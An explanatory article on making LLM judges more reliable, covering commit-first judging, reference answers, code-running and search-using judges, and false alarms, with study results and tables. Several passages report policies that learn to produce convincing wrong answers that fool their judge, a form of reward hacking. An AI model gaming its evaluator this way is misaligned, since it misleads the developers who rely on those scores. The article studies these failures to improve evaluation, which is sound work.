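Developers can change how a judge works without changing the model. The judge can work out its own answer before grading, compare the reply with a reference answer, run code, or search the web. If each procedure worked as intended, it would catch different errors in the Madrid reply:

| Procedure | False total of $580 | Trip over $600 | Prado dated to 1919 |
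|---|---|---|---|
| Judge answers first | Caught, if the judge adds the prices itself | Caught, using the same sum | Caught, if the judge knows the year |
| Reference itinerary | Missed, because its prices differ | Missed, because its prices differ | Caught, if it gives the year |
| Running code | Caught, if the judge chooses to check the sum | Caught, using the same sum | Missed |
| Searching the web | Missed | Missed | Caught, if the judge looks up the date |

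### Committing to an answer first

Qwen3-4B had learned to write convincing errors by training on its own verdicts, and Zhou tested whether a judge would catch them if it solved each problem first. Telling the judge to recompute each problem, and to reject the answer if unsure, left its false acceptance rate at 71.9%. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own result before comparing, and counted an answer as accepted only if it matched that result. The rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the answer throughout.

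Hiding the answer until the judge had finished worked just as well. On all 1,319 test problems, the judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones. At those rates, out of 1,000 answers from before training, it would accept 203 of the 209 right ones and about 9 of the 791 wrong ones. About 96% of the accepted answers would be right, compared with 28% under the ordinary prompt.

A judge that works independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Suppose the correct result is 45 and the answer gives 42. A judge that gets 45 will reject the answer, and so will one that gets 40. Only a judge that also gets 42 will accept it. This puts a limit on the false acceptance rate:

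$$\text{false acceptance rate} \le 1 - \text{solving accuracy}$$

Solving accuracy here is measured only on problems where the answer being graded is wrong. Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of these problems as an independent judge, so it could have accepted at most about 7% of the wrong answers. It accepted only about 1%, which means that when it made a mistake, it usually made a different one from the answer it was grading. With the recompute prompt, the judge accepted 71.9%, about ten times the limit, so the answer in front of it must have influenced its result.

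Requiring an exact match also causes false alarms, because the judge rejects a right answer whenever its own answer is wrong. A judge that often gets the problems wrong will therefore reject many right answers.

When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma policy, some of the gain could have come from longer reasoning rather than independence. Zhou let the independent judge reason for up to 2,048 tokens but capped the ordinary judge at 256.

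When used as a training reward, the method also kept the policy from learning to fool the judge. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's math accuracy barely changed.

On coding problems, the benefit of having a judge commit to its own solution first depended on the judge's ability. When an 8-billion-parameter judge selected one of 16 programs as the best, its approval rate exceeded the real success rate by 38 percentage points. Committing to its own solution first cut this gap to 23 points. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, the same step widened the gap from 59 to 64 points because most of the judge's own solutions were wrong.

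### When the judge makes the same mistake

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) tested the method on four small Python tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs per round for 12 rounds, and the two highest-scoring programs from each round were the starting point for the next. Half of the score came from visible tests and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests measured whether the programs worked. A program counted as a false success if it scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests.

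One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. The winning program correctly merged the interval from 1 to 2 with the one from 2 to 3, but it also merged the interval from 1 to 2 with the one from 3 to 4, which it doesn't touch. Opus described what the faulty line did and cited it as a reason for giving full marks.

| Task and procedure | False successes, first run | False successes, second run |
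|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals, ordinary judge | 90 of 96 | 93 of 96 |
| Merging intervals, judge solves first | 0 of 96 | 0 of 96 |
| Reading durations, ordinary judge | 37 of 96 | 41 of 96 |
| Reading durations, judge solves first | 50 of 96 | 75 of 96 |

The method backfired on the second task, which was to read durations written as text. Opus's own solution wrongly accepted badly formed durations. In one run, the programs ended up passing 67% of the hidden tests, the same as Opus's solution, but the evaluator gave them an average score of 0.99. In the other run, they recovered to 96%. The remaining two tasks produced no false successes because Sonnet solved them from the start.

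These results are consistent with Zhou's limit. If a judge cannot solve a task at all, the limit is 100%, which offers no protection, so the search can settle on the judge's own mistake.

Gozel proposes a cheap check before using the method: ask the judge to solve each task a few times and run the hidden tests on its solutions. The check cost about 15 pence for Opus and 3 pence for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, while Haiku solved it every time. Haiku was also much the better ordinary judge on that task, with only 4 false successes. Neither model solved the duration task.

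The check predicted the failure on durations, but its record on intervals is less convincing. If Opus had a one-in-three chance of solving the task, it would get it right in two separate runs only one time in nine, yet the method worked perfectly in both. Either Opus was lucky or three attempts are too few to measure its ability. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

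Few developers seem to use the method by default. Gozel examined the judging setups that come with eight popular evaluation packages. In 24 of these setups, the judge could have committed to its own answer before seeing the one it was grading, but none required this. Nine told the judge to work through the problem with the answer already in view, the approach that failed in Zhou's test. All nine share a typo, which shows that they come from one prompt.

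The amount of work depends on how many answers share a question. Opus needed only one solution per task to grade 96 programs, but a judge of everyday chat requests would have to work out a new answer for almost every request.

### Why the method does not suit open-ended plans

Many different plans for a weekend in Madrid can be good, so if the judge plans its own trip and picks a cheaper hotel, the difference doesn't show that either plan is wrong.

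A developer could instead have the judge answer narrow questions about the reply. The judge could add the four prices before seeing the stated total, and give the year the Prado opened before seeing the reply's date. As with a rubric, the judge will miss any error that no question covers. For open-ended work, Zhou suggests having the judge commit to a rubric or a set of tests, but leaves this to future research.

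Kumar and colleagues found that comparing an open-ended answer with a single good example can even make judging worse. A judge of news summaries made more accurate complaints when it could see the original article, but adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of that gain. The judge's balanced accuracy was 55% with the reference summary alone and 57% with neither the article nor the reference. The judge may have treated harmless differences from the reference as errors, and a reference itinerary could easily have the same effect. The reference did help on questions with a single answer.

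### Reference answers and judges that are too generous

When a question has one answer, a reference can make up for what the judge does not know, as Krumdick and colleagues showed with finance questions. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found the same need for references in tests covering three languages, where judges without them gave too much credit to wrong answers. Adding a reference changed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with a sample of human labels. Kranti and Vajjala recommend comparing a judge's verdicts with and without references on a small sample before relying on the judge alone.

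The strongest recent judges still have this problem when a question depends on data they cannot see. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 graded 4,530 answers to questions about experimental solar cells, such as the median performance of a group of devices. A program calculated the correct answers from 45,441 device records.

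| What Opus 5.5 saw | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Retrieved material as well | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Reference answer | 0.1% | 2.3% |

The retrieved material barely helped, because eight passages are too few to establish a median that depends on hundreds of papers. Some answers came from a system that queried the database. Opus accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers when it saw only the question and answer, and 26.0% when it also saw the queries and their results. The queries exposed mistakes such as calculating a mean instead of a median. With the reference, Opus accepted 0.8%.

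The judge's average score hid most of these errors because they nearly canceled out. With the retrieved material, the judge marked 20.8% of the answers as correct, close to the true figure of 20.4%. Based on its error rates, it rejected about 310 right answers and accepted about 320 wrong ones.

### When a judge overrides the reference

*Judging Against the Reference*, published in January 2026, replaced correct reference answers with false ones and told 13 LLM judges to grade strictly by the reference supplied. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at following the reference fell from 98.5% with correct references to 49.8% with false ones, because it often relied on its own beliefs instead.

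*Judging Against the Reference* also tested better models and better prompts. GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. On the same science questions, Qwen 3 30B lost 49 points, but its reasoning version lost 14. Stronger instructions to use the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss from 49 points to 34, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.

Ignoring a false reference can be useful in practice. It is more dangerous for a judge to ignore a correct reference because its own belief is wrong. There is some reassuring evidence in the study that, on questions the judges had answered wrongly, they graded about as accurately with the correct reference as with one that matched their own answer.

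Judges can also rely too heavily on a reference when they have no answer of their own to compare it with. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that check the values an AI agent enters into software, such as the ID of a rental car. All four judges in the test did no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.40 to 0.49, when their input contained a wrong value but not the source of the correct one.

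Ma and colleagues then had a separate model read the full record, without seeing the proposed value, and write down what the value should be and why. With this note, every judge's AUROC rose to at least 0.98. The separate model does the same job as a judge that answers first, so its mistakes could mislead the judge in the same way. When the researchers supplied excerpts that happened to contain 59 wrong values, three judges each accepted between 28 and 49 of them, but the largest judge accepted only 2.

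### Judges that run code

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a judge called TIR-Judge to write and run Python before giving its verdict (*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*). In one test, a user asked for a letter written entirely in capitals, with at least 40 O's. The base model, Qwen3-8B, counted 23 O's in the first answer and 20 in the second, then chose the second, saying it had more. TIR-Judge's program counted 58 and 60 and found that the second answer was not all in capitals, so TIR-Judge chose the first.

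The table shows how often judges gave the better of two answers a higher score when they graded each answer separately. A program can check the constraints.

| Judge | Math, no code | Math, with code | Constraints, no code | Constraints, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.5% | 86.0% | 63.9% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.2% | 72.4% | 57.4% | 34.0% |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | – | 88.0% | – | 77.8% |

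Code helped Gemini on both tasks without any training. It made Qwen3-8B much worse on constraints until the model was trained to use it well. Training alone does not explain the gains, because a version trained on the same data without code did worse on reasoning and constraints, though slightly better on chat and safety, where there is little to calculate.

Running code did not give TIR-Judge more factual knowledge. On RewardBench 2, the 8B version scored higher than GPT-4.1 on math (84.1% to 65.2%) but lower on facts (64.8% to 82.9%). The researchers report that TIR-Judge was faster than the judges they compared it with, because they had favored training examples with short reasoning and few code runs.

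*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) presents RewardAgent, which adds separate checks to an ordinary reward model's score. To check a constraint, a language model writes a script and runs it on the answer. On 444 pairs of answers that differed in how well they followed instructions, RewardAgent chose the better answer 75.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% when a language model scored the constraints directly instead of writing scripts.

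A script that adds up the Madrid costs would be no harder to write than one that counts letters. But the judge would still have to decide that the total needs checking and copy the right four prices from the table. If the judge left out the hotel, the script would add the other three prices correctly and return the wrong total.

### Judges that search for facts

To check facts, RewardAgent finds the claims on which two answers disagree, gathers evidence about them, and scores each answer against that evidence. Accuracy on RM-Bench's chat questions was 73.1% with this method, up from 54.0% when the same language model scored the answers directly. The evidence came from the model's memory. When the system used Google instead, its accuracy on the knowledge questions in JudgeBench fell from 68.2% to 60.7%. Peng and colleagues suspect that irrelevant search results caused the drop.

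Many of the facts were evidently already in the model, but it used them only when it had to examine specific disagreements. This supports the view that judges check only what they are told to check. The approach would fail if both Madrid replies gave 1919, because there would be no disagreement to examine.

Search did help in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers et al., 2025). The system split long answers into individual facts and looked up each one. The judge had to choose between two answers, one with errors the researchers had added. With a simple prompt, search raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 63% to 81%. With a more detailed prompt, search raised it only from 78% to 80%. The detailed prompt included an instruction to write an answer for comparison, which may account for some of its advantage without search.

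Findeis and colleagues found that tools improved judging in many cases but not all, with mixed results on math. The extra checks used most of the computing in their experiments. To limit this, the system first assesses whether a tool is likely to help and, if not, uses the ordinary judge. *Beyond Output Correctness* (2026) describes a newer design in which a judge of coding answers can search whenever an answer contains a technical claim it can verify, such as how a library function behaves.

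### False alarms

A judge can catch more errors by rejecting more answers. Zhou had Llama 3.1 8B grade the same kind of programs under two prompts. With a strict prompt, it accepted none of the wrong programs but only 10% of the right ones. With a more balanced prompt, it accepted 92% of the wrong programs and 97% of the right ones. The wording changed how strict the judge was, but under either prompt it could hardly tell right programs from wrong ones.

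Reference answers can cause false alarms too. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an LLM judge graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions against official answers. It accepted about 3% of the answers that human graders marked wrong, but rejected 15% of those they marked right. It sometimes rejected an entirely accurate answer for leaving out detail.

When a judge checks each claim separately, false alarms accumulate. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of true claims and an answer contains 30 true claims. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45%. Farrow and colleagues' search-based check of medical answers wrongly flagged far more than 2% of true claims, if most of the claims it flagged in the original answers were true.

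False alarms do the most damage when a model acts on them. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers using complaints from a judge that couldn't see the task. The share of constraints the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. The share rose instead to 87% when the model revised without any feedback, and to 90% when it was given an accurate list of the failures. Few developers would hide the whole task from a judge, but the share fell nearly as much when the judge saw the user's request without the constraints.

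Requiring the judge to give evidence for each complaint can reduce false complaints. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences of the source material and made the judge cite one for every error it reported, false complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. A similar rule for the Madrid reply could require the judge to list the four prices and their sum before calling the total wrong. A program could then check the complaint before anyone acted on it.
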